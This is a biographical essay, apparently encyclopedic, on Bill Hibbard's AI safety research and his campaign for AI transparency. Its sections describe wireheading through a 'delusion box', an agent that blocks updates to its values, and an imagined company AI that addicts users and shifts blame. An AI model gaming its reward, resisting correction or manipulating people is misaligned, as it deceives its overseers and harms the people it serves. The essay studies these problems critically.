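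Hibbard's charge of contradiction is strong on whether a machine can learn what people mean by happiness, but it doesn't address whether that meaning would motivate the machine. In his 2001 design, the recogniser is fixed early, while the planner keeps improving. The planner could know that a smiley face is not a happy person and still make billions of smiley faces, because the recogniser rewards it for doing so. Yudkowsky wrote that even a perfect recogniser of smiles would not be enough, since the machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

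Hibbard eventually conceded something close to this in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he wrote that his machine would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still called the smiley-face argument wrong, though now "moot". He credited the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem, but the drug in Yudkowsky's 2003 message was already an example of modifying people in this way, so Hibbard had heard a version of the objection nine years before he accepted it.

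Large language models can now explain that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person, and some critics cite this against "Magical Categories", the 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky said the real problem was communicating categories that no training data could fully specify. His defenders reply that he expected a clever machine to know what people want, and that the difficulty is making it care. This is a good answer on motivation, but it does not fit the essay's wording very well. Machines have learned fuzzy human concepts more easily than the essay implied. Correct answers in conversation do not show whether such a concept would remain reliable as the goal of a machine much more powerful than today's.

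### Games and measures of intelligence

From 2008 Hibbard presented his technical work at the new annual conferences on artificial general intelligence. His paper for the first one, "Adversarial Sequence Prediction", is about a game equivalent to matching pennies. Two players secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. Over many rounds, each player looks for a pattern in the opponent's choices while trying not to show one. Hibbard recommended a tournament for programs that play the game, and Tim Tyler, who writes about AI, set one up online in 2011.

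Hibbard also worked on how to measure an agent's intelligence. Any such measure has to average over the environments an agent might face, and his two 2009 papers dealt with how to weight those environments. In 2011 he proposed ranking a predictor by the opponents it could beat, grouped by how much computing time they were allowed. Samuel Alexander and Hibbard published a paper on variations of this measure in 2021. Hibbard says in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his web page of writings on AI, that Alexander wrote the paper and "generously invited" him to be a co-author.

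### The delusion box

Hibbard's most substantial technical paper started from a problem that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had raised in 2011 using Hutter's mathematical theory of agents. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation. Its history, h, is the record of these actions and observations. A utility function u(h) gives every history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected total utility, usually giving later steps less weight.

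Ring and Orseau gave the agent a "delusion box", which changes observations from the environment before they reach the agent. The agent chooses the function d that the box applies, so it receives d(oₑ) instead of the original observation oₑ. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets its reward as part of the observation, so it can set the box to always show the maximum reward of 1.

Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r < 1 the average reward it can earn honestly. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Ignoring it is worth at most

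rP + (1 − P),

which allows for the possibility that the agent could earn a full 1 if there were no box. The box is the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If the honest reward averages 0.8, this happens when the agent is about 83% sure that the box exists, and exploring can make it almost certain. The common name for this behaviour is wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.

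Ring and Orseau argued that agents designed to reach a goal or to predict their observations would also use the box. Agents designed only to gain knowledge would not use it consistently, but few designers want an agent with no other purpose.

### Utility from a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, based his remedy on introspection. He could not see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and was reasonably content about them. He was judging their welfare from his mental picture of the house, and a delusion that distorted that picture would have made him worse at looking after them.

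The remedy has two steps. First the agent infers a model of its environment from its history. Each candidate model is a program q that can involve chance, and the agent chooses the one that maximises

P(h | q) × 2^(−length of q).

The first factor is the probability that the program would produce the observations in the history, given the agent's actions. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, the observations 1, 0, 1 have probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The second factor is larger for shorter programs. For a program ten bits longer than another to have the higher product, it has to make the history about a thousand times more probable.

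Next the agent computes utility from the states of the chosen model, q₀. It cannot be sure what those states are, so it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states. If the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 when he is not, and the model gives him a 90% chance of being healthy, the result is 0.9.

Hibbard's first example has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. They change at every step:

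- new s = old r xor old v, with probability 0.99, and the opposite otherwise
- new r = old s
- new v = old r

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent has two readings, which normally show s and v, and it never sees r. It gets a reward of 1 when its guess matches r and 0 otherwise. Its delusion box is a switch that replaces both readings with any values it chooses.

During a training period the agent can work out that r exists. The readings usually repeat a cycle of seven combinations, but two true-or-false variables have only four states, too few to track the cycle. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off, the cycle usually resumes in the right place, so something outside the agent must be tracking the count. Hibbard wrote a short program to test 1,458 candidate sets of rules, and only the true rules matched the cycle. After training, the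 agent finds the variable in its model that fits the description "not observed" and starts trying to match it.

An agent that keeps watching has an easy task, because r is always what s was one step earlier. If it blinds itself, it can still run the rules forward from the last state it saw, but it misses the random flips. Its guess is right only if an even number of the flips that affect it have occurred, which has probability

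(1 + 0.98ᵏ)/2,

where k is the number of chances for such a flip. Under these rules k grows by four every seven steps. The guess is therefore right about 96% of the time after 7 blind steps, 72% after 70 and 51% after 350. Setting the readings to something pleasant earns nothing, because the utility depends on r. The agent leaves the switch off.

In the second example the agent has to predict a variable it can normally see. The variable is predictable on three steps out of four and random on the fourth, so an agent that sees it averages 0.875 and a blinded one averages 0.5.

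Hibbard also considered whether an agent might rewrite its utility function to make delusion attractive. He proved that it would not, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment cannot read or alter its program. The agent judges any change by its current utility function, and no change is an improvement by that standard.

He admitted that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. The incentive to keep observing also depends on the world being partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned the rules can predict everything without observing, so it has no reason to continue, though a model-based agent would not gain from false readings either. The designer also has to describe in advance what the agent should look for in a model it has not yet learned. "The variable not observed" is easy to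 match, but "John Smith is healthy" requires a reliable way to recognise both the man and his health. This raises Yudkowsky's question about categories again, which Hibbard left to other algorithms.

On his web page Hibbard wrote that the paper "solves the 'wireheading' problem", a much bolder claim than any in the paper. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2013) surveyed the proposed remedies and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain capacity.

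### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) collects messages that Hibbard exchanged with Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, between April and July 2012. They agreed that AGI was dangerous and that safety research should speed up. Muehlhauser also hoped to slow down research on capabilities, which Hibbard thought impossible because businesses, armies and medical researchers had strong reasons to pursue it.

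Their main disagreement was about human values. Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser largely accepted this but replied that ability does not imply motivation. Hibbard then argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so any reasonable way of combining people's values would rule it out. Muehlhauser objected that many people think some fates are worse than death, that some philosophers would prefer a painless extinction to continued suffering, and that a designer would still have to define "human" for the machine.

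Hibbard admitted that he had no proof of a solution, and attributed the difference to intuition. He worried less about an accident that killed everyone than about an AI that had an exact model of its wealthy owners' values and dominated everyone else on their behalf. Muehlhauser was unsure whether the political or the technical problem was harder.

### The prize and the post at MIRI

That December, at the AGI conference in Oxford, the Institute gave Hibbard its $1,000 Turing Prize for the best paper there on safe designs or goals for AGI. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the winner, addresses the error he had admitted in September. It also addresses the circular problem that an AI must be powerful to learn human values, but is safe at that level of power only if it already knows them.

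Hibbard splits the work between two agents. The first only watches and learns. Many separate AIs of human-level ability talk to people on its behalf, and at the end it produces a model of the world that includes a model of each person's values. The second agent acts, using these models to judge possible futures. It shows each simulated person an interactive picture of a future and asks for a rating between 0 and 1.

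The agent asks people as they are now to rate a future. If it asked them as they would be in that future, it could raise its score by changing them. It also counts only people who exist now, so it gains nothing by creating new ones who are easy to please.

In 2001 Hibbard had wanted machines to put their energy where it was needed, as a mother does, but had given no formula. Now he passed each rating through a curve that rises more and more slowly. With a square root, for example, raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.13 to the total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only about 0.05.

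The design requires safe, human-level AIs to do the talking, and building those is already a large part of the problem. A companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, drew on Hibbard's earlier career in visualization. It proposed software to simulate and display the futures an AI of a given design would aim for, so designers could explore them and look for dangers before building anything.

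In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), Hibbard wrote that the prize paper had been "largely forgotten". He felt vindicated by the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which also proposed machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from people. Hibbard acknowledged that he should have cited existing research on inferring preferences from behaviour, and called his curve "a hack".

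The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* reported the prize and named Hibbard as one of four new research associates. It also announced that the Institute would change its name, which soon became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2003 Hibbard had accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process, and he still wanted it to pay more attention to politics. But the Institute was now shifting its money from building a movement to research, and Hibbard was writing the kind of mathematics it wanted.

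### Ethical Artificial Intelligence

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, published in the *Communications of the ACM*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) argued that people could no more monitor the decisions of future AI systems than they can check all the arithmetic computers do today. Exploratory engineering means using mathematics to study how whole classes of machines would behave before anyone can build them. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared such work to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard replied that the first car makers knew that cars would carry people and concentrated fuel at speed, and could have foreseen crashes and fires.

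*Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, which Hibbard put online free in November 2014, combines these papers with new material. It also develops the self-modeling agent he had presented at the AGI conference that August. People's values change, so an agent should update its understanding of them from time to time. But an agent that maximises people's current values has a reason to block the update, since it would then pursue different ones. If the update is a special rule outside the utility function, the agent may decide to remove it.

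Hibbard's solution was to include such updates in the definition of value. The agent learns a function v(ha), the expected value of taking action a after history h, and chooses the action with the highest v. Because v accounts for the updates, the agent's design no longer conflicts with its goal. The agent can also value extra computing power, which makes no sense for the idealised agents of earlier theory because their computing power is already unlimited.

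Hibbard compared this to a DeepMind program that had learned to play seven Atari video games, three of them better than human experts. That program also learned each action's expected score, though it looked only at the latest screen. Hibbard's version is a mathematical definition that nobody could run without approximations. He doubted that anyone could prove such a system ethical and suggested estimating and minimizing the probability of failure.

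The success of the Atari player made Hibbard more confident that true AGI would come, but he was wary of predicting when. In 1983 he had bet that a computer would beat the world Go champion by 2013, and lost. He also admitted that the book's technical chapters had only a weak connection to its chapter on politics, and he still believed the largest risks were political.

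## The campaign for public control and transparency of AI, 2001 to 2026

In the political chapter of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard says he expects people to solve the technical problems of designing ethical AI, perhaps with some of his own ideas. He worries more about who will own the result. Armies, companies and political campaigns use AI to compete, so an AI that does its job well makes one group win and another lose. For example, when one financial trader's program makes money, other traders usually lose money, and he thinks traders under that pressure are unlikely to consider the ethics of their software. A machine can therefore work as its owners intended and still harm other people.

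### The company that knows everybody

The book opens with an imaginary company called Omniscience. It supplies everyone with an electronic companion, in a phone or a piece of jewellery, that can hold a conversation, order food and play chess. All the companions connect to one central AI. The AI uses what it hears to learn who is friends with whom, who does business with whom and who can change whose mind. Eventually it can predict which ideas and products will spread, and work out how to spread them.

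The chief executive cannot follow any of this. Engineers can specify what a self-driving car should do when a cyclist comes up on the right, because the car's model of the streets is a small part of what its passengers know about the world. The Omniscience AI has learned its own model of society, which is too big for any human mind, so nobody can build in such detailed precautions. The chief executive gives up and tells the AI to maximise profits.

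The AI may then find that it earns more if people become addicted to their companions, users press their friends to join, and a popular movement forms against regulating AI. It may be able to shift the blame for any harm, and people who are fond of their companions will be slow to suspect them. Adding "but don't harm anyone" to the instruction does not help much. The AI can ask whether driving a hard bargain or bankrupting the shareholders counts as harm, but the chief executive would have to understand the AI's model of society to answer.

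Hibbard feared this outcome most because it continues an existing business, in which users get a free service and clients pay to persuade them. The scenario is weakest where it moves from predicting people's behavior to controlling it. Knowing people well helps an advertiser, but Hibbard doesn't estimate how much more effective persuasion can become, and in his scenario Omniscience has no competitors trying to persuade the same people of something else.

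### When wealth buys intelligence

Hibbard's other scenario, which he presented at a 2011 workshop as *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, does not require a monopoly. Money cannot yet buy a much better brain, and he names Bill Gates, Warren Buffett, Bill Clinton and Barack Obama as people who rose from relatively humble beginnings by the quality of their minds. Gates and Buffett are doubtful examples, since Gates's father was a prominent lawyer and Buffett's was a congressman. In his scenario, once people can buy larger artificial brains or enhance their own, the rich will buy more intelligence and use it to earn more money.

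Suppose one person has 100 to invest and another has 200. If both earn 5% a year, the second always has twice as much as the first. If the second buys a better mind and earns 10% while the first still earns 5%, then after thirty years the first has about 430 and the second about 3,490, roughly eight times as much. The ratio grows only if a better mind brings a higher rate of return, which Hibbard takes for granted.

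He expected the loop to change the whole distribution of intelligence. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 44 scores above 130 and one in 740 above 145. On the same curve, only one in 76 billion would score above 200, twice the average. The sizes of ships, buildings and computers instead follow a power law, in which very large examples are rare but not nearly so rare. Hibbard gives no formula, but a simple one shows the difference. If the smallest mind has size 1, let

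share of minds larger than x = 1/x².

The average size is then 2. One mind in 16 is more than twice the average, one in 400 is more than ten times the average, and the largest of eight billion minds would be roughly 45,000 times the average.

Hibbard's evidence from language is a better guide than IQ to how equal people are now. Psychologists fit IQ scores to a bell curve, and a score of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of 100. In language, an English speaker can learn French, and nearly everyone can follow a political argument. Hibbard thought the largest artificial minds would discuss public policy in languages that average people lack the neurons to learn. In his 2015 interview with Muehlhauser, he called this "effectively the end of democracy".

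Hibbard thought it most likely that the most intelligent would be compassionate and that everyone else would live on "really great" bread and circuses. He did not expect most people to starve.

An AI that took account of everyone's values might replace the vote. In the political chapter, Hibbard takes the ratings from his prize-winning design and gives each person d a weight c(d):

u = Σ c(d) × u(d).

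Here u(d) is the person's rating, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose Ann owns 90% of an AI, Ben 9% and Cal 1%. They rate one plan 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and another 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. With equal weights, the second plan wins by 0.73 to 0.40. With weights in proportion to ownership, the first wins by 0.83 to 0.62. The formula does not determine how the weights are set, so it works equally well for all humanity or for one rich man. Hibbard admitted this weak link between his mathematics and his politics to Muehlhauser.

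He was also uneasy about his own design. It would have to know everyone well enough to predict their values, and he called it "collectivist and intrusive", which went against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He considered letting people opt out, but those who opted out completely would have only other people's compassion to protect them. Giving each group its own AI would avoid a single all-powerful system, but he called the choice "a real dilemma" because the systems would compete and he could not predict what that would do to humans.

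### From regulation to open source

In 2001 Hibbard proposed a law requiring machines to love all humans, and he continued to call for regulation backed by public education. He told Muehlhauser that Americans need a licence to own explosives, and thought it absurd to leave superhuman AI unregulated. But he expected the details to be difficult. The 1933 US banking law was 37 pages long and its 2010 successor was 848, because the banks' lawyers had helped complicate the later law. AI companies would also have lawyers, assisted by AI. He acknowledged that such laws would be as ambiguous as the rules he had rejected for machines. He hoped the public would understand the issue and defend its own interests, as it had with car safety.

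The public would need information to understand the issue. In his 2008 workshop paper *Open Source AI*, Hibbard argued that the people who design and finance superhuman AI act for all humanity, whether they like it or not. Anyone who acts for others may be tempted to serve their own interests, and the usual safeguard is to let the people they act for see what they are doing.

Hibbard also wanted as many people as possible to look for errors. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed itself. The AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Hibbard added that an AI's intentions also have to operate in that world. If he was right, public inspection was the next best option. Even if a proof were possible, someone would need to check it.

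Finally, he cited his experience with Vis5D. None of his fears about releasing its code had come true, and its users were constantly generous, unlike those of a proprietary system in his department. He called this evidence anecdotal. It also has little bearing on misuse, since people can do little harm with weather animations.

Eight years later, Hibbard turned the argument into a petition with Ben Goertzel, David Hanson and other colleagues. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, published on 11 March 2016, asked developers to disclose what AI is used for and how it works. It argued that users could resist hidden persuasion if they could see it, and that people in poor countries could adapt open AI to local needs without waiting for a company to find it profitable. Goertzel led an open-source AGI project, and Hanson ran a robotics company. iCog Labs, a firm in Addis Ababa,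 put the petition online.

### Who else gets the code

Publishing the design of a powerful AI also gives it to people who would misuse it. Hibbard raised this problem himself in 2008, and answered that well-meaning developers would have to stay ahead and that their AIs would help to stop harmful ones. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, where secrecy has arguably helped. He argued that rulers have a reason not to use nuclear weapons, because doing so wrecks their own economies, whereas using AI selfishly makes them richer and stronger and lets them prevent anyone else from building one.

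Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, raised the same objection within days of the petition. Replying to *Getting the word out about the petition*, in which Hibbard asked supporters to publicise it, she said she favoured transparency about what AI is for and how it works, but thought it dangerous to release the code of advanced AI, which might be buggy or lack safeguards against bad actors. The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar case in "Should AI Be Open?", in which "Dr. Good" might lose the race to a careless "Dr. Amoral" or a malicious "Dr. Evil".

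Hibbard replied to both on 16 March in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that only a few institutions could afford the computers for the first human-level AI, and that the AI would have to interact with the world to learn. Governments could detect a secret project by these signs, and would stop it if public opinion was strong enough. He also thought a sudden leap in intelligence was unlikely, because the winner of the race would already be using its computers efficiently. Larger mammal brains also need more connections per neuron, which suggests that minds are hard to enlarge quickly.

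He then asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good. Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official tests, and trade secrecy had helped the company hide this.

The Volkswagen case is a good argument for letting outsiders inspect software, but they can do that without publishing it. The argument about detection applies to people who have to build an AI from scratch, but Krakovna was worried about people who are given a finished one. They need no training data, and running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original, so a government would find them much harder to spot.

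In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom distinguished between kinds of openness that Hibbard wanted together. He thought openness about goals and safety methods was probably good in both the short and long term, but that openness about source code could make the race between developers closer, leaving the leader no time for safety work that would slow it down.

### The White House, Asilomar and the later proposals

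In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public how the United States should prepare for AI. Felten and Lyons (2016), who worked there, reported 161 responses. Hibbard's, titled "Transparency in Artificial Intelligence", was number 96. He had some support in the collection the office published, where the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton also recommended "open source by default". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed forcing companies to open their software. It argued that consumers and policymakers could not understand the code, that the systems keep changing as they learn, and that companies would invest less if they lost their intellectual property. It preferred to let regulators audit a system when there was evidence of harm.

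The government's report came out that October. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI called it "very promising" because it recommended research on longer-term capabilities. Hibbard complained in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that it compared AI to advances in mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth. The report recommended transparency for federally funded state and local AI systems, but Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system.

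He made the same complaint about the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference in California in January 2017. Two of them call for transparency, one about why an AI caused harm and the other about AI in court decisions. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) found both much too narrow. Under other principles, AI should follow human values, but he argued that people's values conflict, and that without wider transparency the public would have to trust technology companies to settle the conflicts fairly. He refused to sign the principles. He also noted that nobody had invited him to the California conference, although he had attended the previous one in Puerto Rico.

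In February 2016 Hibbard became a senior advisor to the AI Initiative of The Future Society, a policy group at the Harvard Kennedy School.

Hibbard set out his fullest plan in May 2020. *Preserving Human Freedom in the Information Age* (Hibbard, 2020) proposed five policies for all "information processing equipment", from phones to AI servers. People could say what they liked through this equipment and limit who received their messages, but they could not be anonymous. Companies would have to name their officers and major owners. Everyone could read the source code and designs of any equipment that affected them or held information about them, with an exception for some military systems. Human courts, not machines, would decide who was liable for harmful speech.

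Hibbard conceded that most people could not use source code, but he expected a few specialists to study it and explain it to the rest, as they do in internet security. This is a reasonable answer to the Center for Data Innovation's first point. He rejected private audits because he thought secrets about AI would be so valuable that no auditor could resist a conflict of interest. The ban on anonymous speech fits poorly with his fear of governments that use AI to control opinion. Dissidents often need anonymity, and limiting the audience does not help someone who wants to criticise the government in public.

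### How far the campaign reached

Hibbard's web page lists ten letters that the *New York Times* printed between 2004 and 2017, on subjects including AI, souls and Mars, and six that it did not print. The page also lists six opinion articles he sent to the paper, none marked as published. One of them, *We Need AI Transparency* (2019), warned that AI would give absolute power to those who control it. The *Guardian* also rejected the last, *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), which proposed that democracies cut off internet access to any AI that communicates with the public unless its owners disclose everything about it.

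He spoke at universities and appeared on Al Jazeera America and in a History Channel programme about Nostradamus. The petition apparently did less well. The announcement drew 100 views and one outside reply, from Krakovna. The petition page, *Transparent AI*, now shows raw code where the form and the list of signatures should be.

The alumni magazine On Wisconsin published a long profile of Hibbard in 2018. In it, Goertzel called his writing on transparency influential among AI researchers, and Cyrus Hodes of The Future Society praised his ability to notice what other people miss, though both had worked with him. Molly Steenson of Carnegie Mellon University was more sceptical about talk of superintelligence in general. She said that many of its promoters stood to make money from the idea, and that it distracted from practical questions. Hibbard had no product to sell, and he thought that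 frightening scenarios could draw the public into the debate.

In June 2025, Hibbard noted on his page that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "advocates for AI transparency". This was still the page's latest entry in August 2025. Amodei wanted a national rule requiring developers to publish how they test their most powerful models and reduce the risks. In his 2023 article, Hibbard had asked for source code, design documents, training procedures, and the goals and instructions that owners give their systems.

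The disclosure laws of 2026 are much closer to Amodei's version. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but they give the fuller technical documentation to regulators on request. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and a report on each new model that includes its intended uses. It lets them remove trade secrets, a protection Hibbard objected to in the Volkswagen case. Neither law requires companies to publish source code. The AI Act bans some harmful forms of manipulation, which was Hibbard's main fear, but the public must rely on regulators to find them. No evidence connects either law to his campaign.

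### The forecasts

Hibbard lost his 1983 bet on Go by about three years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, the same week the petition appeared.

In 2001 Hibbard thought Kurzweil "overly optimistic" for expecting intelligent machines in about 30 years, and guessed they would take about 100. By 2015 he generally deferred to Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, a period of radical change driven by superintelligence, by 2045. He repeated both dates to On Wisconsin in 2018. At the end of 2026, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they still make mistakes that a careful person would not. Hibbard's guess of 100 years now looks far too long, and 2029 looks reasonable.

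His prediction about companions was more accurate. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he expected something like the Omniscience devices within 15 years. ChatGPT appeared eight years after he first put the book online, and more than a billion people now use AI, though several companies compete for these users.

In 2008 Hibbard predicted that democratic governments, which have far greater resources than any other institution, would win the race to superintelligence with an open-source design. Private companies now lead that race and keep the designs of their best models secret.
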